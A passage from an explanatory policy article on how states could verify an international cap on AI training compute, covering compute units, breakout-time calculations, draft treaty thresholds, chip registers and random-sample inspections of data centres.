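# Verifying a compute-limit agreement when another state controls the AI training facilities

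## What a compute limit is and why control of the facilities matters

A compute limit caps how much computing power, or compute, a state or company may use to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Compute is counted in arithmetic operations or in chips. Researchers have proposed such limits because they worry that increasingly capable AI systems could help people build biological weapons or break into infrastructure, or could act outside anyone's control. Limiting compute is one way to keep development below an agreed level. A limit agreed between states is of little use, though, unless each state can tell whether the others are keeping to it. This is hardest when the state being checked also controls the training facilities' buildings, electricity and staff.

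### Training compute and its units

Training turns an untrained neural network into a working model. The network has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A computer feeds it a batch of text or images, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and moves on to the next batch. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and the total number of operations is the run's training compute. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also uses compute. The same chips can usually do either job, so a facility that serves users today could train a new model next month.

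The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number done per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip built for AI work, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so one H100 running at that speed for a day does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

Fleets contain chips of different ages and makers, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Nvidia's older A100 is a little under a third as fast as the H100, so 100,000 A100s equal roughly 32,000 H100-equivalents.

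US export rules use a third measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For the H100, that is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The formula includes bit length because a chip processes short numbers faster than long ones, so a seller could otherwise make a chip look weak or strong by choosing which speed to quote.

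All of these units leave out memory and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed as the H100, but it has more and faster memory, which helps with many AI jobs. This matters because the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

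Large training runs need large buildings. If a very large run takes about 10^26 FLOP and the chips reach a third of their peak speed in practice, a single H100 would need about 9,500 years to finish it, and a cluster of 100,000 would need about 35 days. The chips have to combine their partial results repeatedly during the run, so engineers normally connect them with very fast links on one site. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the cluster would draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling.

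### Why limit compute and not data or algorithms

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board that gives the views of independent scientists and not the position of the United Nations, gives five reasons to base verification on compute. First, frontier training requires compute, and the amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. Second, large clusters are physical and hard to conceal. Third, one party can withhold chips from another. Fourth, compute can be measured. Fifth, chip production is concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

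Data and algorithms don't meet most of these criteria. Someone can copy either across a border in seconds, and the original owner still has it. An inspector can count the chips in a hall but can't establish that a state has deleted its last copy of an algorithm.

Still, compute is a proxy for what the parties care about, the capabilities of the resulting models. The Board concedes that current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to an outside party, which is a large part of the case for limiting something countable. As developers find more efficient training methods, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model, so a limit grows looser each year unless the parties revise it.

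The concentration of the supply chain may not last. On 20 November 2026, President Trump said of chip sales that "China makes chips too" and would make its own if the United States stopped selling, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, a limit that relies on control of the supply chain can work for some years, but he is not an impartial judge, since he had just defended the administration's chip curbs.

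### Who hosts and who relies

The host is the party whose territory contains the facilities and whose authorities decide who may enter them. A relying party must decide whether the host is keeping its commitments. A supplier provides the host with chips, equipment, software or other promised help. Who fills these roles depends on the arrangement, and a proposal that works in one arrangement can fail in another.

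Two rivals may each run their own facilities at home, as the United States and China do. Each is then the host for its own facilities and a relying party for the other's. Neither can enter the other's data centres without consent, so each monitors the other from outside through national technical means, which are methods such as satellites and signals interception that need no permission. Either side can also respond to cheating by cheating itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board regards this as the demanding case. Without cooperative access and trust, it argues, the chips and software would have to detect and respond to tampering, and the parties would have to audit the components together to rule out secret "backdoors".

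In other cases, the host runs chips that it bought from a supplier, as in the deal under which the United States provides chips for data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The supplier relies on the host not to divert the chips or use them for forbidden work. The host relies on the supplier to keep delivering chips, spare parts and software updates, and may fear that deliveries will stop for reasons unrelated to its conduct. The supplier has the most leverage before delivery, and the host gains leverage with each chip that arrives.

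Renting complicates this second arrangement because a developer that cannot buy chips can rent time on them in a third country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could use such rentals to get around checks that depend on where the chips are. The host state must then answer for a tenant whose work it may not understand. The US government moved on 16 November to restrict this kind of remote access for Chinese customers. Four days later, Trump said that he would not let US companies build data centres abroad at all. If his administration enforced such a ban, the supplier would have far fewer facilities under foreign control to worry about.

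The last arrangement is a joint project in which several states pool money, chips and staff and put the facility in one member's territory. The other members rely on the host, whose police control the roads and whose grid operator controls the power. In a crisis, the host could expel the foreign staff and keep the machines. The host also relies on its partners to provide expertise and parts, and not to use the site to spy on it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests a narrower version, in which the parties jointly build and physically secure neutral data centres for running sensitive computations during verification. Joint guards at the site reduce the host's advantage, but the host still controls the surrounding territory.

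In all of these cases the host controls the evidence as well as the chips. It decides when inspectors may enter, whether a sensor keeps its power supply and which engineers may talk to visitors. If the host refuses access, the relying party cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it is cheating, because an honest host also has reasons to keep inspectors at a distance. The Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" in which even basic facts, such as a site's location or its computing capacity, can reveal strategic secrets.

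### Three questions that people confuse

Evidence of whether the host is complying now includes chip counts, power readings and records of workloads, which are the computing jobs that run on the chips. An inspection that finds everything in order on Monday doesn't show whether the host is complying on Friday unless monitoring continues in between.

Whether the host could stop complying quickly is a question about capacity. The usual measure is breakout time, the time a host would need to complete a forbidden training run once it decided to do so. Leaving aside the time to prepare the software and the data, it is roughly

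breakout time = F ÷ (N × s × u)

where F is the size of the forbidden run in FLOP, N the number of chips, s the peak speed of each chip and u the share of that speed which the chips reach in practice. With the figures used above, a host that owns 100,000 H100-equivalents is about 35 days from completing a run of 10^26 FLOP, even if it has spent the whole year scrupulously serving customers. With 10,000 chips it is about 350 days away. Hidden chips count as well: another 50,000 at an undeclared site would cut the 35 days to about 23.

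The relying party needs to be able to notice a breach and respond to it in less than the breakout time. If inspectors visit once a month and the host starts the forbidden run the day after a visit, they may discover it with five days left. Monthly visits are ample for the host with 10,000 chips. An agreement that caps only the size of each run therefore leaves a host with many chips permanently close to breakout. Also capping the number of chips lengthens the breakout time, but the host must then give up chips it may want for permitted purposes.

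Sensors cannot measure whether the host intends to keep its commitment, so the relying party has to weigh what the host would gain or lose by cheating and how its politics might change. US-China talks on AI offer a small warning about such judgments. Officials from both countries held a first intergovernmental dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from before the September 2026 summit, attributes this mainly to staffing by generalists who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. A channel for talks is much easier to drop than a treaty, but a relying party that had correctly judged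 the intentions of the 2024 negotiators would still have learned little about their successors.

A host may be in breach because it filed its chip reports late, yet still be a year away from any dangerous training run. Another may have no violations on record and a breakout time of five weeks. Better instruments help most in checking whether a host is complying now. Breakout time depends more on what the agreement lets the host own, and the host's intentions depend on incentives that inspectors do not control, although a good chance of detection is one of those incentives.

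### What exists on 4 December 2026

No binding international limit on training compute appears to be in force. The United States and China have agreed to talk. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, which overlooks their earlier talks in Geneva. At the Washington summit that followed, Trump and Xi agreed to hold the talks regularly. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House fact sheet, which uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The fact sheet announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel between the two countries for incidents. China's foreign ministry described both in similar terms, according to The Straits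 Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The fact sheet does not define an incident. A channel of this kind carries messages after something has gone wrong, and it does not commit either government to declaring chips or admitting inspectors. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set a further limit when he wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

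Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no content, date or method. The Chinese account, as summarised in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship.

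It is unclear whether the dialogue's November exchange took place. KJZZ's report on the trip covers the leaders' meeting but no separate session of officials. The two governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange, since the leaders had planned to discuss the incident channel there, but that is a guess.

Companies have gone further than governments in their public statements. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a global slowdown in the development of advanced models, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Their firms have formally committed to less. Signatories of a White House accord met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal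 controls by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) limits compute.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. The Asia Society analysis predicts a layered set of expert channels and narrow confidence-building measures instead of a single treaty, and says these would take at least one to two years to emerge. Evidence on how to verify a compute limit therefore comes from proposals, technical pilots, chip-export arrangements and older arms-control and nuclear practice. Nobody has yet tried the methods on a state that had signed such a limit and wanted to cheat.

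## Turning the commitment into claims that can be checked

A promise helps a relying party only if some observation could show that the host has broken it. "We will not build dangerous AI" fails this test, because the two sides could argue for years about what is dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which sets out a detailed model treaty, defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. On that definition, nobody could gather evidence against a host until it was too late. The draft therefore adds a presumption that unauthorised AI development exceeding its compute limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors have some chance of finding out whether a training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, while they can't observe the developer's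 aim.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe verification as giving one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no current AI rule comes with an independent technical way to confirm that a developer has reported its training compute accurately or disclosed all its runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Outside verification matters even more when a rival state is doing the reporting.

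Researchers from the US, China and elsewhere have begun to work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and ten colleagues (2026) examine how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". They discuss three complementary ways of verifying such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The paper commits neither government, and they caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

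To turn a promise into a claim that can be checked, the parties have to agree on what they are counting, on which machines and over what period. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts FLOP either as 16-bit equivalents or as the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer who trains on 8-bit numbers can't report each operation as half of one. It defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new examples) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its definition of a cluster includes chips in the same place, chips with fast links between them and chips that work on one job over any network. Without these definitions, a host could exceed the intended limit and still truthfully claim to have complied.

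### Three promises rewritten

The table covers three promises that a compute agreement might contain. The promise not to pass on chips, weights (the trained values of a model's parameters) or computing time needs a separate claim for each, because they leave different traces.

| Promise | Claim that evidence could contradict | Evidence needed | Access the host must grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above the threshold | Between 1 January and 31 March, no training run on the host's territory used more than 10^24 FLOP | A complete list of sites and chips; a log of workloads; power and network readings to compare with the log | None for satellite images and customs data; entry for counting chips; entry and chips with activity logs for checking runs |
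| No passing on of chips | Every chip on the register is at its declared site or on a transfer that the host announced in advance | Serial numbers, customs records, payment records, location signals | None for customs and payment data; entry for reading serial numbers; special hardware for continuous location checks |
| No passing on of weights | No copy of a declared model left its site except in logged transfers | A record of all outgoing traffic; searches at the exits | Recording equipment on the site's external links; guards or inspectors at the gate |
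| No passing on of computing access | No customer outside the agreed list used more than an agreed number of chip-hours | Customer identities, bills, usage records | The cloud provider's accounts; interviews with its staff |
| No training or release without agreed safety tests | The run paused at each agreed point until testing ended, and the released version is the one that passed | Dated results tied to one exact set of weights; the test code; the release date | A monitored site where outsiders run the tests, or hardware that proves which code ran on which model |

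The training promise covers every machine on the host's territory, and nobody can watch them all. The relying party has to establish that the host's list of sites is complete, that the chips at those sites ran only the workloads in the log, and that no logged run exceeded the limit. Good evidence for one of these claims doesn't settle the others. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which the relying party captures all traffic into and out of a data centre and computes timestamped hashes of it (short digests that change if anyone alters the data). The host must later show that its declared workloads match those hashes. This could rule out undeclared work inside the cluster, but it does not cover chips at a site the host never declared.

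Parties can also choose a narrower claim. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example "This compute is only being used for inference and not training." With 2025 algorithms, training needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so heavy traffic between chips would be evidence against the host's claim. The drawback is that the host gives up even permitted training on those chips, and it would probably accept that for only part of its fleet.

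Chips are easier to trace than weights or algorithms, because each chip has a serial number and can be in only one place. Weights are stored as files. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which a 25-gigabit-per-second link can move in a little over five minutes. The sender keeps the original, as with algorithms, so an inventory would not reveal the transfer. The checkable claim therefore has to concern what leaves the facility, both over network cables and through the doors, since someone could carry out a drive.

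Renting out computing time does not move chips and may not move weights. The evidence is in billing and identity records that the host's own companies keep, so this is the weakest claim in the table. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required cloud providers to report very large clusters, on the assumption that providers could identify and report relevant training. That assumption is much less safe when the provider answers to the host.

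It is easier to check that a safety test took place than to agree on what it shows. The *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also employs Scher and his co-authors, says evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI is still difficult. It mentions safety cases as another option. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use is safe. Airlines and makers of medical devices already have to produce safety cases.

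The parties also have to agree on who writes the tests. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of a Tsinghua University centre, Dong objects that models are judged dangerous mainly by standards that US institutions wrote for US products. If the Chinese government took this view, it would put little weight on an American report that a model had passed.

Secrecy may be easier to deal with. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, describes cryptographic techniques that let one party run agreed code on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. A host could use them to show that a model passed a test while keeping the weights secret. It could still submit a safer model for testing than the one it releases, so the claim in the table ties the result to the released version.

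### What the host has to allow

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into three classes by whose cooperation each needs. This is the most useful way to sort them for a relying party that doesn't control the facilities.

Wasil and colleagues count satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence as national technical means, which don't require the host's consent. A relying party might use these to notice a large building that gives off unusual heat, or chip imports far beyond what the declared sites could use. The host can try to avoid detection by building underground, placing a data centre inside a power plant, buying through shell companies or making its own chips.

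Access-dependent methods are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Inspectors can match serial numbers to an inventory, add up a site's computing power and interview staff. But a hall of legitimate chips looks much the same whether the chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Wasil and colleagues expect that inspections of data centres could detect unauthorised training only if the chips keep some form of activity log. Without such logs, the relying party can learn about the host's capacity from an inspection, but little about how the host has used it.

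Hardware-dependent methods build the check into the chip, which reports its location or signals a forbidden use. The nearest precedent that Wasil and colleagues found is a line of Nvidia graphics cards whose firmware and drivers detected when the owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. These methods require the countries that make advanced chips to agree on design rules, and they don't cover chips already in use unless someone can retrofit them. A host might also alter the firmware or fake a chip's location.

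If the host withdraws its consent, the relying party is left with satellites, trade records and informants, so it should know in advance which claims it could test with those alone. According to the table, these are claims about the existence of large sites and big movements of chips. Wasil and colleagues leave checks on safety tests to future work, and their ten methods provide little evidence about weights.

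Harder cases may become possible to verify. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, which makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, concludes that it would be feasible for states to verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. States could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but others would need major investment.

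### Where the drafts put the limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them, all from 2025, specify numbers: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licence or monitoring for runs above | Ban on computing speed above | Licence or monitoring for speed above |
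|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for later training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The strictest ban, from Scher and colleagues, starts at 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the loosest ban's threshold. They chose this limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. Developers had already exceeded it by 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit. They describe many of their numbers as best guesses.

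Speed caps limit what a host could do as well as what it does. A cap of 10^19 FLOP/s equals the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, and a cap of 10^20 equals that of about 100,000. If the chips reach 40% of peak, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take almost eight years at the lower cap and about 290 days at the higher one.

The Scher draft includes a procedure for each number. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other states could join later, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the technical work. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every party would move each cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Each party would also submit a register of its chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. A party that wanted to move chips would give 14 days' notice and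 wait for approval.

Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of total FLOP before starting. On-site US and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. It could also test finished models, mainly to learn whether the thresholds need revising. The draft only partly fulfills the promise about safety tests, because it has no general rule that a model must pass a test before release.

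At declared sites, the parties would accept continuous verification through inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared workloads. If this did not give enough assurance, the host would have to switch the chips off. Suspicion about an undeclared site could lead the Council to call a challenge inspection, with access due within 24 hours of the call. But the Council decides by consensus, and the United States and China are both members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This makes the provision weakest for the two most important hosts.

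### How fast a check must be

The breakout times assume that an H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, about 40% of its peak. Each chip then performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per day, so 1,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10^22 per day and reach 10^24 in about 29 days. The other entries use the same calculation.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
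| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A relying party has to fit three things into this time: the wait until the next check, the time to turn a suspicion into a finding, and the time to respond. In the worst case the host starts just after an inspector leaves. If T is the breakout time, L the time needed for the finding and the response, and n the number of visits that the relying party wants before it is too late, the longest safe interval between visits is

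interval = (T − L) ÷ n

The Scher draft gives a rough idea of L. A host has five days to explain itself after another party raises a concern, and one day to open a site after the Council's call. If deliberation and action take another eight days, L is 14 days. For n, the number of visits, suppose that each visit has a 70% chance of exposing a forbidden run. The chance of missing the run is then 30% with one visit and 2.7% with three. This assumes that the visits are independent, which is optimistic, because a host that fooled one team would probably fool the next.

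With these assumptions, a host with 1,000 chips and a limit of 10^24 FLOP needs a visit every five days. A host with 100,000 chips and a limit of 10^27 FLOP needs one about every 92 days, or once a quarter. If the host has 100,000 chips and the limit is 10^24 FLOP, no schedule of visits works, because the run would finish in seven hours, well before a 24-hour deadline for access. The relying party would then need continuous monitoring and some means of stopping the chips without a meeting. Alternatively, the parties could make large-scale training impractical by restricting the bandwidth between chips, which the Scher draft also allows.

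These intervals depend heavily on the assumed speed. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, rather than the five years given above, because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization. At that speed, 1,000 chips would finish in about 12 days, so two weeks of procedure would be too slow even if an inspector noticed the run on its first day. Since the host knows its real efficiency and the relying party doesn't, the relying party should plan for the faster speed.

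The legal limit may also be lower than the amount of compute the parties consider dangerous. If training runs became dangerous at 10^26 FLOP and the limit were 10^24, a host with 100,000 chips would break the agreement within seven hours but need 29 days to reach the dangerous level. The parties could then base their deadline for responding on the 29 days and treat the first breach as an early warning. This works only if they are right about where the danger begins, which nobody can yet establish.

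Some violations leave no time to respond. Weights can leave a site in minutes, and nobody can recall a copied file, so inspectors who check weights periodically can only assign blame afterwards. The relying party has more time to respond to a chip transfer, because the buyer must install the chips and complete a training run before the transfer does its full damage.

### How the limit comes loose

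Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. To keep the same models out of reach, the parties would have to lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. The host with 1,000 chips would need 10 days for a forbidden run after one year and about one day after three. Visits every five days would be adequate at the start but too infrequent within the first year. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues report that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven.

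According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls, because small facilities resemble ordinary buildings. Inspectors can still monitor each declared chip, and they can track new ones because the industry is concentrated. Scher and colleagues would slow the threshold's fall by restricting research into more efficient training, which would mean checking a claim about what thousands of researchers are working on instead of a claim about machines. The technical body they propose could also lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but keeping them lower for more than 30 days would need the Council's approval, which the United States or China could veto.

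A limit on training compute constrains a model's ability less when more of that ability comes from later stages. A host could improve a model that existed before the agreement through reinforcement learning, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). The Scher draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP addresses the first method, but 1,000 chips can perform that much computation in under three days. The limit applies to each run, and the draft's definitions contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A host might therefore present one long job as several short ones, although inspectors could refuse approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by using more compute for each question, which no training limit covers. The claim "no run exceeded 10^24 FLOP" could thus be true even if the host's systems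 had become much more capable.

If the claims to be checked are about individual buildings, a host could satisfy them and still breach the agreement by splitting a training run across sites. Suppose a host puts 16 chips in each of 100 ordinary offices. The 1,600 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days, or 36 if slow links between the offices halved their speed. The Scher draft counts chips that work on one job as a single cluster, so the host would be in breach. But an inspector at any one office would find a permitted number of chips, and outsiders would struggle to detect a site that small.

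The host could also divide the work between companies or countries, each of which reports a share below the threshold. To close this gap, the parties would have to apply the limit to each model and count all the FLOP used on one set of weights, wherever the work took place. Inspectors would then need the training history of each model, including any work done in countries that never signed.

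## Checking that the declared chips are where the host says

To check whether a host's chips took part in a forbidden training run, the relying party first has to know which chips the host has and where they are. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to find out. Inspectors can visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras, or the chips can send signed replies over a network that show roughly where they are. Inspections could start almost at once, while secure remote checks would take at least two years to develop.

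Both authors assume an adversary that would spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. This is sensible for a state that owns the building, because it has the chips to itself for months at a time and can bring in any equipment it likes. The closest existing example is a scheme for monitoring exported US chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

### The declaration and the sales records

The host begins with a register like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but this register must give each chip's position down to the rack and server. An inspector can then go to any listed position and see whether the right chip is there, whereas testing a bare total would require counting every chip.

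The relying party then compares the list with records that the host did not write. Chip makers know which serial numbers they shipped and to whom. If their records show 100,000 chips sold into the host's territory and the host declares 99,000, the host must explain the other 1,000 before any inspector travels. This removes the easiest way to cheat, which is to leave chips off the list. A host that wants to divert 1,000 chips must declare them and pretend they are still in their racks, which a physical count can expose.

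Sales records work best for new chips. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips, and firms could document every transfer from the plant to the data centre. Older chips are harder to trace because millions were already in use by late 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. A chipmaker's records also cover only sales to its own customers, often server builders that sell to others. If the host makes its own chips, as China does, the relying party gets an independent production record only if inspectors work inside the host's factories.

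US export rules produce some of these records as a by-product. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts chips for companies with US headquarters if someone reports the shipment. The exporter, re-exporter or transferor must make that report, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the host doesn't compile the list.

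Malaysia may soon collect the other half. In November its trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the two governments compared their lists, they would carry out the first step of a chip declaration, although for export control and without a compute limit.

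The lists will differ even when the host is honest, because some chips are in transit or under repair and some serial numbers are mistyped. The parties can reduce these differences by fixing one date and hour that both lists must describe. Inspectors then use the remaining differences to decide where to look.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't open every server in a large facility. Scher and Thiergart propose that they look for a random sample of the expected chips, and elementary probability gives the sample size. Suppose that the host has declared N chips and d of them are not there. The inspector picks n entries from the list at random and goes to look at each one. Any particular missing chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Let b be the chance of missing the shortfall that the relying party is willing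 to accept. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Treating the escapes as independent slightly overstates the chance of missing the shortfall, so the rule requires a few more checks than necessary.

If a host declares 100,000 chips but 1,000 are missing, and the relying party accepts a 5% chance of not noticing, then 0.05^(1/1,000) is about 0.997 and the number of checks, n, is 100,000 × 0.003, or about 300. If only 100 chips are missing, 0.05^(1/100) is about 0.970, and the inspector needs about 2,950 checks. The table also shows how long the missing chips would take to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, with each running at 40% of an H100's peak speed, as assumed earlier for breakout times.

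| Chips missing from 100,000 declared | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Time for the missing chips to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 300 | 29 days |
| 100 | 2,950 | 290 days |
| 10 | 25,900 | 8 years |

Small shortfalls take many checks to find, but the host would need a long time to do anything forbidden with so few chips. The relying party can therefore choose d by working backwards from the limit. If it wants to catch any diversion that could reach 10^24 FLOP within a month, d is about 1,000 and 300 checks are enough. It should choose a smaller d if it suspects that the host has undeclared chips elsewhere, since diverted chips would add to them.

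Larger fleets also need more checks, because the number of chips that makes a dangerous run possible stays the same as the fleet grows and so becomes a smaller share of the total. Finding a 1% shortfall takes about 300 checks whether the host has declared 10,000 chips or a million, but finding 1,000 missing chips among 500,000, a shortfall of 0.2%, takes about 1,500.

Repeat visits can replace a large sample. If 100 chips are missing, an inspector who makes 300 checks has a 26% chance of finding that any are gone. Ten visits of 300 checks, each with a new random sample, raise the chance to about 95%, provided that the same number stays missing throughout. The 100 chips would need 290 days to complete the forbidden run, so monthly visits would probably expose the shortfall in time. Larger shortfalls require more frequent visits, because more chips would finish the run sooner. But each visit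 can be shorter. For a 70% chance per visit of finding that some of 1,000 chips are missing, the chance assumed earlier for the visit schedule, about 120 checks are enough.

The calculation no longer holds if inspectors check every chip in each server they open. H100s usually come eight to a server, and a host that diverts chips will probably take whole servers, so 1,000 missing chips would be 125 missing servers out of 12,500. An inspector who opens 38 servers and reads all eight chips in each has checked 304 chips but has only about a 32% chance of finding a gap. To reach the calculated chance of detection, inspectors would have to spread the 300 checks across about 300 different servers.

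### Who picks the sample and why nothing may move

The inspector has to control how the 300 chips are selected, because a host that picked them would pick only chips that are there. Even a random sample fails if the host learns early which entries are in it. When 1,000 of 100,000 entries are false, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them on average. The host could pass the inspection by filling just those positions, which a technician could do with an hour's notice.

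All movement of chips has to stop at every declared site before the inspectors reveal the sample, and must not restart until the last check is done. Suppose the host has ten sites with 10,000 declared chips each, and 100 chips are missing from each. If movement stops at all ten sites at once, the inspectors can treat them as one fleet and spread 300 checks among them. If they go from site to site while trucks are running, the host can use the same spare chips to fill the gaps at each stop.

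The halt applies to hardware, and the chips can mostly keep running during it. At five minutes a check, ten inspectors would finish 300 checks in two and a half hours and 2,950 in about 25 hours. A host can probably tolerate the shorter halt every month. The longer one would delay repairs for a day, which gives the parties a practical reason to avoid setting d very low.

The host may in turn suspect that the inspector will steer the draw towards racks that run military or commercially sensitive work. To prevent this, each side can seal a random number in an envelope beforehand. They open both once the halt has begun and use the sum to generate the sample, so neither side can choose it alone.

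At each position the inspector must also confirm that the chip is the declared one. A printed label is weak evidence, because the host controls the building and has the tools and time to print another. A better check is to send the chip a new random number and have it return the number signed with its private key, a secret code stored in the hardware. Because the number is new each time, the host can't record the right answer in advance. MIRI also proposes that inspectors examine chips for tampering, which would mean removing a few of the sampled modules.

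Inspectors can find missing chips by taking entries from the register and looking for those chips on the floor. To find extra chips, they have to choose positions in the hall at random and look up whatever they find there in the register. A host might keep undeclared chips in a declared hall because it is the one place where heavy power use and cooling need no explanation.

### What happens between visits

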